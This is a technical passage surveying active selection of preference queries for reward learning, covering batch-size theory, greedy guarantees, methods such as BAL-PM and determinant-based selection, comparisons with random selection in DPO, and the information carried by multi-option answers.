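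Studies in other fields offer some guidance on batch size. *CLAMShell* (2015), which describes a system for fast labelling by crowds, found no significant link between batch size and learning speed for batches of 10 to 40. In a text-classification experiment in *Diversity Enhanced Active Learning with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), batches of 5 or 10 did better than batches of 50 or 100, especially early in training. They also did better than choosing one text at a time, which surprised the researchers. This can happen because choosing one text at a time is itself greedy, considering only the immediate gain, and the diversity of a batch may partly correct for that.

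*Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* (Gentile, Wang and Zhang, 2022) proves that an algorithm that balances informativeness against diversity can learn at nearly the best possible rate, with only a mild dependence on batch size. All three results concern labels rather than preferences, but they suggest that the exact batch size matters little within a sensible range.

### Guarantees across rounds

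The 63% guarantee for greedy joint selection covers a single batch. For a series of questions, Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that greedy selection gathers at least 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions, or 2.3 times as many for 90% of the information. This seems to contradict the warning from Myers and colleagues that greedy information gain is not guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the best.

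The two statements compare greedy selection with different benchmarks. The 2019 proof treats information gain as a function of a set of queries, and that function has diminishing returns only while the answers are unknown. The proof therefore supports a comparison with the best fixed list, chosen before any answer arrives. Myers and colleagues compare greedy selection with the best adaptive plan, which can choose each question based on all earlier answers.

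The guarantee holds against a fixed list, even for a system that adapts. Suppose the best fixed list has k queries. At any point, the information the list could still add is at most the sum of what its queries would add separately, so at least one of them would add at least 1/k of that information. The greedy choice adds at least as much. On average, each pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k picks the system has at least 63% of the list's information. The argument works for any batch size, as long as errors are independent and the system builds each batch by greedy joint selection.

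A fixed list of questions can be a very weak benchmark. With 1,024 possible speed limits, ten questions asked in sequence find the limit and give 10 bits. Ten cuts fixed in advance divide the limits into only 11 groups, so they give at most 3.46 bits, and 63% of that is 2.2 bits.

A guarantee relative to adaptive plans usually requires a stronger property, which Golovin and Krause (2010) introduced in *Adaptive Submodularity*. A score is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question never rises as earlier questions are answered, whatever the answers are. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) points out that a score can have diminishing returns for fixed sets and still lack this property.

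Information gain is such a score. Suppose the system is 90% sure of a yes-no taste, and a question about it gets a 90% reliable answer. The question is worth 0.211 bits. After the expected answer, asking again is worth 0.030 bits. But 18% of the time the answer is a surprise, which returns the belief to 50–50, and asking again is then worth 0.531 bits. The average falls to 0.120 bits, so fixed sets have diminishing returns, but one of the two answers raises the value of the next question. (Volume removal, for all its faults, does have the property, according to Myers and colleagues.)

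### How badly greedy questioning can fail

Myers and colleagues base their warning on *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010). Without noise, choosing questions greedily by information gain identifies the right hypothesis with, on average, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. The bound is loose, since for the 16 speed limits it allows 15.1 questions, more than the number of possible cuts, while greedy questioning needs four.

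With noise, they construct cases in which the greedy method needs about n/log n times as many questions as the best plan, where n is the number of hypotheses. Their construction is abstract, but it translates into preferences as follows. A person has ten independent yes-no tastes and a 50% chance of having mixed up the two buttons for the whole session. The pool contains three kinds of question:

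- A question about a single taste gives no information about the tastes by itself, because a yes could be a mixed-up no.
- A control question with an obvious answer reveals whether the buttons are mixed up, but nothing about the tastes.
- A question that the mix-up doesn't affect checks whether the person has one particular combination of all ten tastes.

The best plan is to ask the control question and then one question per taste, 11 in all. The greedy method scores all 11 at zero and checks the 1,024 combinations one by one, which takes about 512 questions on average.

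This failure can happen only when many answers share an error. If errors are independent given the reward function, a question scores zero only when every plausible reward function predicts the same answer probabilities, and then no later answer can make the question useful. A designer who suspects a shared error, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand option, can add it to the unknowns the system tries to learn. In the example, the control question would then score 1 bit.

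Golovin and colleagues' own remedy scores a question by how well it separates hypotheses that call for different decisions, and has a guarantee of 2 ln(1/p) + 1. They tested a fast approximation of it on simulated choices between lotteries, trying to identify which of four economic theories had produced the answers. The approximation beat information gain when the theories' parameters were known but did marginally worse when they were uncertain. Both beat random questions, so the extreme failures seem to be rare in practice.

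### Theory about the number of rounds

In *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, Chen and Krause (2013) prove that, for adaptive submodular problems, greedily chosen batches are competitive with the best batch policy and in some cases need only slightly more queries than a fully sequential policy.

But batches of a fixed size can also do badly. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) proves that in the worst case, a fixed batch size r does worse than sequential selection by a factor that grows roughly as r/log² r. The paper also gives an example with hidden groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on items. Picking an item reveals its whole group, and the score is the number of different groups found. With ten groups, ten picks find all ten if you see each result before the next pick, but only about 3.7 if you choose all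 the items in advance, because most picks land in the largest groups.

They show that a flexible schedule does much better. The number of rounds only has to grow with log n · log k, for k picks from n items, to come close to the 63% guarantee against the best sequential plan. Their rule for ending a batch uses a ratio that they call the information gap:

$$\frac{\max_Q \mathbb{E}\big[\text{gain of } Q\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_Q \text{gain of } Q\big]}.$$

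Both averages run over the possible answers to the questions already in the batch. The numerator is the value of the best next question if the system must choose it now, and the denominator is the value if the system can wait for those answers before choosing. The system keeps adding questions to the batch while the ratio is at least 1 − ε.

The ratio is 0.5 after the first of the 16-level speed questions, so the system should ask that question immediately. For independent tastes that are all equally uncertain, the ratio stays at 1 until the batch covers them all. In the four-level example, the ratio is 0.61 at 90% reliability, 0.81 at 75% and 1 at 60%. The theorem doesn't apply to information gain, which isn't adaptive submodular, but the ratio still measures the right quantity.

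### A schedule for preference queries

Biyik and colleagues used a fixed batch size. They suggest, but did not test, starting with small batches and enlarging them, since the first answers are the most informative. A reasonable version of this for pairwise queries follows.

1. Ask the first few questions one at a time. Everyone starts from the same prior, so the system can compute these questions in advance and store them as a tree. Five rounds of two-way answers need only 31 stored queries, and nobody has to wait.
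2. Build later batches by greedy joint selection, and stop adding queries when the information gap falls below about 0.9. Estimate it on a random part of the pool, because a short list of today's best queries leaves out those that would become valuable after a surprising answer. A cheaper rule is to end the batch when its joint gain reaches about 1 bit. That allows two queries worth 0.5 bits each, or ten worth 0.1, if they overlap little.
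3. When some answers arrive before others, multiply each posterior sample's weight by the probability it gave to those answers, and rescore the queries still waiting. If a new query now beats a waiting one by a clear margin, say 20%, rebuild the rest of the batch.
4. Draw fresh posterior samples after each batch, or sooner if the weights become concentrated. After 5 bits of information, only about 31 of 1,000 samples still carry much weight.
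5. Stop when further answers are no longer worth the effort of giving them.

To decide when to stop asking questions, Bıyık and colleagues proposed in 2019 to subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop as soon as the best result is negative. They present this rule as optimal, but the example of the surprising answer shows that it can stop too early. If the cost is 0.22 bits per question, the first question, with a gain of 0.211 bits, has a net value of −0.009 bits, so the rule stops before asking it. However, the answer has a 0.18 probability of being surprising, and the second question would then have a gain of 0.531 bits. Asking the first question, and the second only after a surprise, has an expected net value of −0.009 + 0.18 × (0.531 − 0.22) = 0.047 bits. It is therefore safer to look at least one answer ahead before ending the session.

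## Selecting comparisons for language-model reward models

Projects that train language models buy comparisons hundreds or thousands at a time. They use them to train a reward model, a neural network usually built on the internal features of a pretrained language model. The exact joint score takes far too much computation at this scale, so researchers have developed selection methods that need less. Studies disagree on whether these methods beat random selection, largely because the studies select and measure different things.

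### Too many answer patterns, too few samples

A batch of 320 pairwise comparisons has 2³²⁰ possible answer patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁶), too many to list. BatchBALD, the greedy joint selection method from Kirsch and colleagues, can sample patterns instead, but with M posterior samples its estimate of the batch's information gain still cannot exceed about log₂ M bits. For neural networks, the posterior samples often come from an ensemble of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes five networks as a common choice. Five networks limit the estimate to about 2.3 bits for the entire batch, so after the first few picks almost every remaining comparison appears to add nothing.

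Small ensembles also distort the scores of single comparisons. Suppose 80% of the belief favours reply A and 20% favours reply B. Five independent draws from that belief will all favour the same reply 33% of the time, and the program will then treat the question as settled. If the belief is split equally, all five will still agree 6% of the time. Real ensembles probably agree more often than this, because their members are trained on the same labels and often share the same pretrained features.

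In an early attempt, Gleave and Irving (2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*) used real human comparisons of text summaries and selected the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions varied most, but found no significant improvement. On synthetic data, where they knew exactly how noisy the answers were, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were only weakly correlated with the truth, even in the best case.

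Small networks allow better ways to get samples. Zhou and Biyik represent the belief as a bell curve over 200 numbers, which a fixed matrix converts into a full set of network weights. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, updates the curve with a few matrix operations. Drawing another reward model then takes one matrix multiplication instead of a training run, so they could use 100 samples. They tested five ways of representing the belief on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries chosen one at a time and 12 random seeds. Information gain was the only score that made active selection at least as good as random selection for all five. The filter also did best when every method had only five samples, so its advantage came partly from better samples, not just more of them.

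Zhou and Biyik don't know whether the filter would work for reward models as large as language models. Researchers working on language models have mostly kept small ensembles or a single network and changed the selection rule instead.

### Sampling by score

Stochastic acquisition, the random draw by score that did well on labelled images, is the simplest of these rules.

1. Score every comparison in the pool on its own, for example by information gain.
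2. Raise each score to a power c to get a weight.
3. Draw b comparisons without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

As a shortcut for step 3, the program can add independent Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each weight and take the b highest totals, which gives a draw from exactly the same distribution.

The scores reflect the belief before any of the batch's answers arrive. The ranking will have changed by the time 100 answers are in, and the noise crudely allows for that. The method doesn't measure overlap between questions, but a cluster of near-copies can fill the batch only if it holds most of the total weight.

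Suppose a pool contains 1,000 near-copies of one good question, which score 0.5 bits each, and 99,000 other comparisons, which score 0.1 bits each. Top-b selection fills a batch of 320 entirely with near-copies. With c = 1, the near-copies have 4.8% of the weight and take up about 15 places in the batch. With c = 8, they have more than 99.9% of the weight and fill almost the whole batch.

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues found that the power c made little difference in their labelling experiments, and that c = 1 generally worked well. The same was true of a softmax version, which weights each comparison by e^(c × score). A third version, which uses only the rank of each score, was much more sensitive to c. They see no reason to keep using top-b selection.

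Their default settings may not suit preferences. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tuned the same three methods on human comparisons of summaries. They settled on a power of 8 and, for the softmax, c = 10,000, the largest value they tried. The softmax probably needed a large c because noisy comparisons have low scores. If every score lies between 0 and 0.1, a softmax with c = 1 makes the best comparison only 11% more likely to enter the batch than the worst, so selection is almost random. The power version doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves its probabilities unchanged.

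### BAL-PM: spreading the batch over prompts

Melo and colleagues proposed a method of their own, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM). It combines the information gain of each comparison with a bonus for prompts unlike those already selected. (A prompt is the text that both replies respond to, such as a post to be summarised.)

1. Run the language model once over the whole pool and store its last-layer features for each prompt, and for each prompt together with each reply.
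2. Train an ensemble of small networks on the stored features and the labels collected so far.
3. Compute the information gain of every comparison from the ensemble.
4. Find the distance from each prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour in feature space. Count how many prompts within that distance are already in the training set or the batch.
5. Add the comparison with the highest combined score to the batch, update the counts of its neighbours, and repeat until the batch holds 320.
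6. Collect the labels and return to step 2.

For a comparison Q about prompt x, the combined score is

$$IG(Q) + \eta\left[\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{digamma}\big(n(x)+1\big)\right],$$

where D(x) is twice the distance from step 4 and n(x) is the count. The bracket comes from a standard way of estimating entropy from the distances between points, so maximising it spreads the selected prompts out. The digamma function behaves much like a logarithm. With the published settings, η = 0.01 and d = 1, the n-th selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01/n. The penalty is small, but so are the information gains it competes with. The prompt term has more influence in the early batches and less later, once the selected prompts cover the space.

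The pool held about 92,000 human-labeled comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Over five seeds, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out human choices equally well. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. It also beat all three stochastic methods on both tests. The reduction on Reddit posts stayed between 31% and 33% when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

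Without its prompt term, BAL-PM simply selects the b comparisons with the highest information gain. On Reddit posts this did no better than random selection, whatever the size of the language model, though it did help on news articles. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, while the full method's batches had almost no repeated prompts until the pool ran short of new ones. Keeping only the prompt term also made the results worse.

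Melo and colleagues attribute the failure of top-b selection to redundancy, which is probably only part of the explanation. They note that annotators in such datasets agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time. If two annotators share the same tastes and make independent mistakes, each one's answers are 72% to 85% reliable. Asking the same question again then gives 53% to 81% as much information as asking it once. Two comparisons on one prompt usually show different replies, so they overlap less than an exact repeat would. Having 30% repeated prompts therefore seems unlikely to cancel the whole benefit of selection. Badly estimated scores could explain the rest of the failure, as Gleave and Irving suspected.

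The prompt term also fails to detect some overlap between comparisons. If 320 different posts each come with a long, complete summary and a short, vague one, all 320 comparisons test the same trade-off, but BAL-PM's prompt term measures only how much the posts differ. It penalises two comparisons on one post even when one tests accuracy and the other tests tone.

The label savings don't count the validation set. Melo and colleagues acquired about 24,000 labels through selection, but they also used 33,083 labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training and to tune the settings. A new project would have to collect a validation set too, or make do with a smaller one.

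### Fisher information: scoring a batch by a determinant

D-optimal design, which performed best among the methods Shen and colleagues compared, comes closer to the joint information gain. They treat the last layer of the reward network as a linear reward w · Φ, where the earlier layers compute the features Φ. For a comparison with difference vector ψ, the reward gap is w · ψ, and the Bradley-Terry model converts this gap into the probability p of picking the first reply.

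The second derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to w measures how much that answer narrows the belief. It equals −p(1 − p)ψψᵀ whichever reply the person picks, so the system can compute the narrowing before the answer arrives, without listing answer patterns. The matrix p(1 − p)ψψᵀ is the Fisher information of the comparison.

Now suppose the belief over w is roughly Gaussian, with covariance matrix Λ⁻¹. The contributions of independent answers add up, so a batch B changes the inverse covariance from Λ to about

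$$\Lambda_B = \Lambda + \sum_{i\in B} p_i(1-p_i)\,\psi_i\psi_i^{\top}.$$

The entropy of a Gaussian is a constant plus half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance. The expected drop in entropy is therefore

$$IG(B) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\Lambda_B - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\Lambda.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the batch, so the best batch has the largest log-determinant. The same criterion extends to queries with more than two options. If w is not Gaussian or the p's are badly estimated, the formula is only a rough guide, but its value is not capped at log₂ M.

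The penalty for overlap appears when one more comparison joins the batch. Its extra gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + p(1-p)\,\psi^{\top}\Lambda_B^{-1}\psi\right),$$

where ψᵀΛ_B⁻¹ψ is the variance that remains in the reward gap between the two replies. Take a comparison with p = 0.5 and a variance of 4. It adds ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits and halves the variance along its own direction, so a parallel comparison of the same length adds only ½ log₂ 1.5 = 0.292 bits. A comparison about an unrelated direction with the same variance still adds the full 0.5 bits.

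The formula gives higher scores to pairs of replies that differ a lot in their features but are close in predicted reward. The highest score does not always go to a pair whose replies are equally likely to be chosen, though. If two replies differ only in a quality the person already seems to like, a bigger difference makes the choice more informative about how much they like it, up to the point where they would choose the better reply 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with very different rewards to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

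The approximation is poor while the belief is still wide. In the example above, with a reward gap of mean 0 and variance 4, the exact information gain is 0.33 bits, and the formula overstates it by half. With a variance of 64, the formula gives 2.04 bits for an answer that can carry at most 1 bit. The formula gets closer to the exact value as the belief narrows. For deep networks, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are. The calculation also treats the features as fixed, but retraining the network after each batch changes them.

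A designer can build the batch greedily.

1. Compute ψ and p for every candidate from the current reward network.
2. Build Λ from the comparisons already labelled, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.
3. Add the candidate with the largest p(1 − p)ψᵀΛ⁻¹ψ, update Λ, and repeat until the batch is full.
4. Collect the labels, retrain the network, and start again.

With 64 features and 20,000 candidates, selecting a batch of 1,000 takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, which can be done in seconds. The log-determinant has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies.

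Shen and colleagues use a faster shortcut that loses part of the penalty. They start with every candidate in the batch, compute how quickly the determinant would fall as each candidate's weight shrinks, and keep those with the steepest falls. This compares each candidate with the whole pool rather than with the others selected. Suppose 100 candidates test one feature and four test another, and each would be worth 0.5 bits alone. For a batch of four, the shortcut selects all four comparisons about the rarer feature, which are worth 1.16 bits together. The greedy version selects two comparisons about each feature, which are worth 1.58 bits.

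The replies came from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even with the shortcut, reward models trained using determinant selection ranked replies more accurately than those trained using the other methods, and more consistently across five seeds. In a practical test, they were also better at picking the best of 500 replies to a prompt. Results for determinant selection improved as batches shrank from 1,000 comparisons to 125, while the other methods showed no clear trend.

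### When precision stops mattering

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that selecting questions by a determinant favors precision even where it has no use. Suppose the reward gap between two replies is estimated to lie between 1 and 5, and the gap between two others between −0.5 and 0.7. The first range is wider, but the same reply is better throughout it. The second range includes zero, so the better reply is unknown, and a system that only has to predict choices should ask about that pair.

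Their greedy rule scores a comparison by

$$\text{half-width of the confidence interval} - |\text{estimated reward gap}|.$$

The score is positive only while the interval includes zero. In the paper's example, a person cares strongly about all but one of d features and has a weak preference, of strength ε, about the last. A rule that uses only the interval's width keeps choosing questions about every feature until it has settled the weak one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The paper's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

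One experiment tested the rule on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, using a linear reward on the fixed features of a 2-billion-parameter model. Labels were requested in batches of 50, and results were averaged over 50 runs. Selecting comparisons with the rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than random selection and four other methods. Determinant selection did well early but then stopped improving. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gap gave slow improvement at first but later caught up.

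They also had each reward model choose the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the chosen replies with two other reward models. On average, the new rule did better than every baseline, though its lead over determinant selection was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

These findings don't really contradict Shen and colleagues. Determinant selection is meant to learn all the weights, which helps to rank hundreds of replies, while Zhao and Jun measured how often the model picks the better of two replies. Shen and colleagues also didn't include a rule like Zhao and Jun's among their eight. But Zhao and Jun's rule scores each comparison separately, so it could fill a large batch with near-copies. In their synthetic tests, the smallest-gap method similarly concentrated on difficult comparisons that all tested the same direction, and it learned little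 about other directions.

### A sixth of the data

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) claim the largest saving, in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They tested selection for both reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model without a separate reward model, by making preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a reference model.

Thirty language models from 12 families each replied to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble predicted the reward of each reply and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a selection rule picked two replies per prompt for a language model to compare. Every prompt received one comparison, so the rules did not select prompts. They scored each pair of replies separately.

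The table shows the improvement over an untrained starting model, both on the average of four benchmarks after DPO and on a reward-model benchmark. Melikidze and colleagues count differences as significant if they are at least 0.008 on the average or 0.02 on the reward-model benchmark.

| How the rule picks two replies | Replies judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
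| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two replies likely to be the best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A likely good reply and a likely bad one (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by DeltaUCB or DRTS beat DPO trained on 60,000 random ones, which is the source of the one-sixth figure. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match those trained on the full original dataset.

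The saving for DPO has little to do with information gain. If the system is 95% sure which reply will win, the answer carries at most 0.286 bits, yet the rules that select such pairs did far better than the one that selects uncertain pairs. The method in the bottom row, which always prefers a 32-billion-parameter model's reply to a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, requires no answers from anyone and gave the highest score after DPO. A wide gap in quality gives DPO a good reply to imitate and a bad one to avoid, so these pairs are valuable training examples even when the label is easy to predict.

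For reward models, where information should matter, the uncertainty rule beat random selection by 0.019, just short of the threshold for significance. DeltaUCB's lead of 0.061 is more convincing. Its score is the largest gap that is still plausible, so it depends on uncertainty as well as the expected gap.

More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection after DPO comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model judges the replies. DRTS also led on mathematics and instruction following, but by only 0.031 and 0.022. The saving counts only comparisons, not the 30 replies that must be generated for every prompt. Generating them may cost more than the labels if the annotator is a machine.

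### Random selection under equal budgets

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It studied online DPO, in which the model being trained writes replies, a judge compares them, and the model learns from the result before writing more. Random and active selection had the same number of labels and training steps, and each setting was run with three seeds. The four language models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

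One active method first selects the prompts for which the language model is least certain what to write. It then selects the pairs of replies whose implicit rewards differ most. A reply's implicit reward measures how much more likely the reply is under the trained model than under the reference model.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active method in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, model and judge, and a lower one in the other 10. Many of the differences are well within the noise, but random selection had the higher win rate in all six combinations with a judge from the GPT-5 family. For the 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-5 as judge, the trained model beat its starting point 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Each round of querying and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection, 181 seconds instead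 of 9.

Active selection helped prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained against the weakest judge, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 12.4 percentage points with random selection and 0.4 points with active selection. Some of the random runs collapsed and others didn't, and the standard deviation between seeds was 14.1 points. But active selection didn't prevent collapse in every setting. With Llama-3.2-3B, the same weak judge and general instructions, the active runs lost 9.4 points on average, while the random runs gained 1.1.

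These failures could be invisible in the win rate. In one run, the model's replies shrank until all 16 test replies were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they select, in whether they allow for overlap, and in who provides the labels.

| Study | What the rule selects | Treatment of overlap in a batch | Labels from | Result against random selection |
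|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing pairs | Ignored | People | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Existing pairs, with new prompts favoured | Counted for prompts | People | 33% fewer labels |
| Shen and colleagues | Pairs from 500 random prompts a round | Counted against the pool | Reward models | Better ranking and better chosen replies |
| Zhao and Jun | Existing pairs | Ignored | People | Higher accuracy |
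| Melikidze and colleagues | Two replies for every prompt | Ignored | A language model | Large gain for DPO, smaller for reward models |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then pairs of replies | Ignored | Reward models and language models | No consistent gain |

The last two rows conflict most sharply, because both studies select pairs with a large predicted gap. The most likely explanation is the pool of replies. Thirty models of very different sizes produce replies of very different quality, so many pairs have a large gap, whereas one model's replies to the same prompt tend to be much more alike.

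The two groups also predicted the gap differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate ensemble on the labels, while Oh and colleagues used the implicit reward of the model being trained. That model starts out identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero at the first step and the choice of pairs is arbitrary. Later in training, the rule selects pairs that the model already separates well. No study has yet kept the rule fixed and changed only the pool of replies, which would show how much each of these differences matters.

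The judge is a less likely explanation. Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from active selection with judges of very different quality, and active selection lost most consistently with the strongest judges. The metric matters because DPO benefits from clear examples and a reward model from informative ones, so the same selection rule can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, always pairing the same large and small model ranked first for DPO and last for reward models.

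Differences between the pools also help explain why selection saved so many labels for Melo and colleagues, while an uncertainty rule helped reward models so little in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The Reddit pool has about 14,000 prompts with six or seven comparisons each, so even random selection repeatedly picks the same prompts. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* every prompt gets exactly one comparison, so random selection already provides the diversity that BAL-PM has to select for.

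A project that trains a reward model on human labels may therefore save perhaps a third of the labels by choosing comparisons with a rule that combines information and diversity. The savings will probably be smaller if the project already has more distinct prompts than it can afford to label. For DPO, collecting replies from models of varied quality and pairing good replies with bad ones seems more useful than choosing comparisons to reduce uncertainty.

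### A fair test of selection

A project can find out whether selection pays on its own data with a pilot study along these lines.

1. Give every method the same prompts, replies, starting model and training procedure. Change either the pool or the selection rule, never both at once.
2. Include several baselines. Besides plain random selection, try random selection with at most one comparison per prompt, and a method that uses only diversity, such as BAL-PM without its information term. Adding top-b selection by information gain shows whether handling overlap makes a difference. For DPO, add a rule that needs no labels, such as always preferring the larger model.
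3. Count every label, including those for the first training set, for validation and for tuning. Compare the methods at several budgets and report how many labels each needs to reach the same performance. Report computing time and the cost of generating replies separately.
4. Get the labels from people if people will provide them in the real project. A model used as a judge may be far more consistent than annotators who agree 60% to 75% of the time, and a rule tuned on consistent labels may handle repeats badly. Ask two people about some of the comparisons to measure the noise.
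5. Run enough seeds. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, reliably detecting a difference of one point takes about 16 runs per method. Three runs can detect only differences of well over two points. Using the same seeds and data splits for every method reduces the number needed.
6. Test the reward models on comparisons drawn at random from the prompts and replies the system will face. A test set chosen by one of the selection rules would contain too many of the cases that rule prefers.
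7. Measure something besides the reward model's accuracy. Let each reward model choose among new replies, or train a language model with it, and have people or an independent judge compare the results. In Zhou and Biyik's control tasks, the reward models from different active methods led to similar behaviour, even though some predicted preferences better than others. For language models, check standard benchmarks and the length of replies as well, since a win rate above 70% can come from a model that has stopped answering.

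## How information grows with the number of options

Adding options to each question is an alternative to adding questions to each batch. Picking the best of four options can provide twice as much information as picking the better of two, and ranking all four can provide more than four times as much. How much of that information a real answer provides depends on the kind of mistakes people make.

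### Ceilings for each response format

An answer with C possible values carries at most log₂ C bits. A best pick among K options has K possible values, and a full ranking has K! possible values. An answer that names both the best and the worst has K(K − 1) possible values, because there are K choices for the best and K − 1 remaining choices for the worst.

| Options, K | Best option (bits) | Best and worst (bits) | Full ranking (bits) |
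|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.58 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 4.91 | 9.49 |
| 8 | 3 | 5.81 | 15.30 |

A pair gains nothing from a fuller format, because naming the better option also names the worse one. (Bıyık and colleagues raise a pair's ceiling in another way, by letting people answer "about equal", which makes it log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.)

The maximum information from picking the best option grows slowly, since doubling the number of options adds only one bit. Six video clips can give up to 3 bits as three separate pairs, but only 2.58 bits as a single best-of-six question. Per option shown, a best pick gives at most 0.5 bits with two options, 0.53 with three, 0.5 with four and 0.38 with eight. For a full ranking, the maximum per option rises from 0.5 bits with two options to 1.91 with eight.

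### What an answer needs to reach its ceiling

Information gain is the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward function were known. A question with C possible answers therefore yields log₂ C bits only if the system assigns each answer the same probability beforehand and the reward function fully determines the person's answer.

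Suppose the system assigns one of four options a 70% chance of being picked and the other three 10% each. Even a person who never makes mistakes then provides only 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four options were equally likely.

For rankings, the first condition is harder to meet, because a simple reward function may not allow every order. If the reward is linear in a single feature, such as speed, the person ranks the options either from fastest to slowest or from slowest to fastest, so their ranking gives at most 1 bit, however many options they see. With two features, six options can appear in at most 30 of their 720 possible orders. This is because the weight vector's direction is a point on a circle, and the order changes only at directions where two options tie. Each of the 15 pairs ties in two opposite directions, which cuts the circle into at most 30 arcs. Ranking six options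 can then give at most 4.91 bits instead of 9.49. At least five features are needed for six options to be able to appear in every order.

### Mistakes as a noisy channel

People also break the second condition, because they make mistakes. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, model these mistakes as a noise channel, the communications engineering term for a line that garbles some of its messages. The message sent is the option z that is best under the person's reward function, and the message received is the person's answer y. A table P(y | z) gives the probability of each answer for each best option. In this model, those probabilities depend only on which option is best, not on how much better it is than the others.

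Write u_z for the probability, under the current belief, that option z is truly best. The information gain is then

$$IG = H\Big(\sum_z u_z\, P(\cdot \mid z)\Big) - \sum_z u_z\, H\big(P(\cdot \mid z)\big).$$

The choice of options affects this formula only through u. The formula's maximum over u is the channel's capacity, and k questions can yield at most k times that capacity under any strategy. If the designer can always construct options that give this maximum, each greedily chosen question yields the full capacity, so greedy questioning is optimal for any number of questions.

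When options can be made to order, the current question can always reach the capacity, so a plan can't gain by asking a less informative question now to set up a better one later. The options weren't made to order in the example of the mixed-up buttons, where the greedy method never chose the control question it needed.

When a person's errors fall evenly on the wrong options, the ideal question makes each option equally likely to be truly best. Pallone and colleagues prove that such a question always exists if the reward is linear and the designer can vary the features freely, at least within a small region. For three or more options, this requires at least two features. To construct a question with K options, they use a two-dimensional slice of the feature space, divide the directions the weight vector can take into K wedges of equal probability, and place the options so that each is best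 in one wedge.

A moderately unbalanced question can give only slightly less information than a balanced one. Suppose a person picks the best of four options 90% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other three. If each option is equally likely to be the best, the question gives 1.37 bits. If the chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it gives 1.26 bits.

With other patterns of error, an extra option can reduce the information gained. Suppose a person shown three options always overlooks the third and, when it is the best, picks one of the other two at random. A balanced question with all three options gives 0.667 bits, but a balanced question with only the first two gives 1 bit. This is the capacity of the channel, and the only way to reach it is to leave out the third option.

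### The break-even point for larger queries

If a person picks the truly best option with probability p and otherwise errs evenly, the noise has two parts. The system is unsure whether the answer is right, which is worth h(p) bits. When the answer is wrong, the system also doesn't know which of the K − 1 wrong options the person will pick. The information gain of a balanced question is therefore

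$$IG = \log_2 K - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1).$$

At p = 0.9, this gives 0.53 bits for a pair, 1.37 for four options and 2.25 for eight. People may well be less accurate with larger sets, so a designer also needs to know how far accuracy can fall before the extra options stop adding information.

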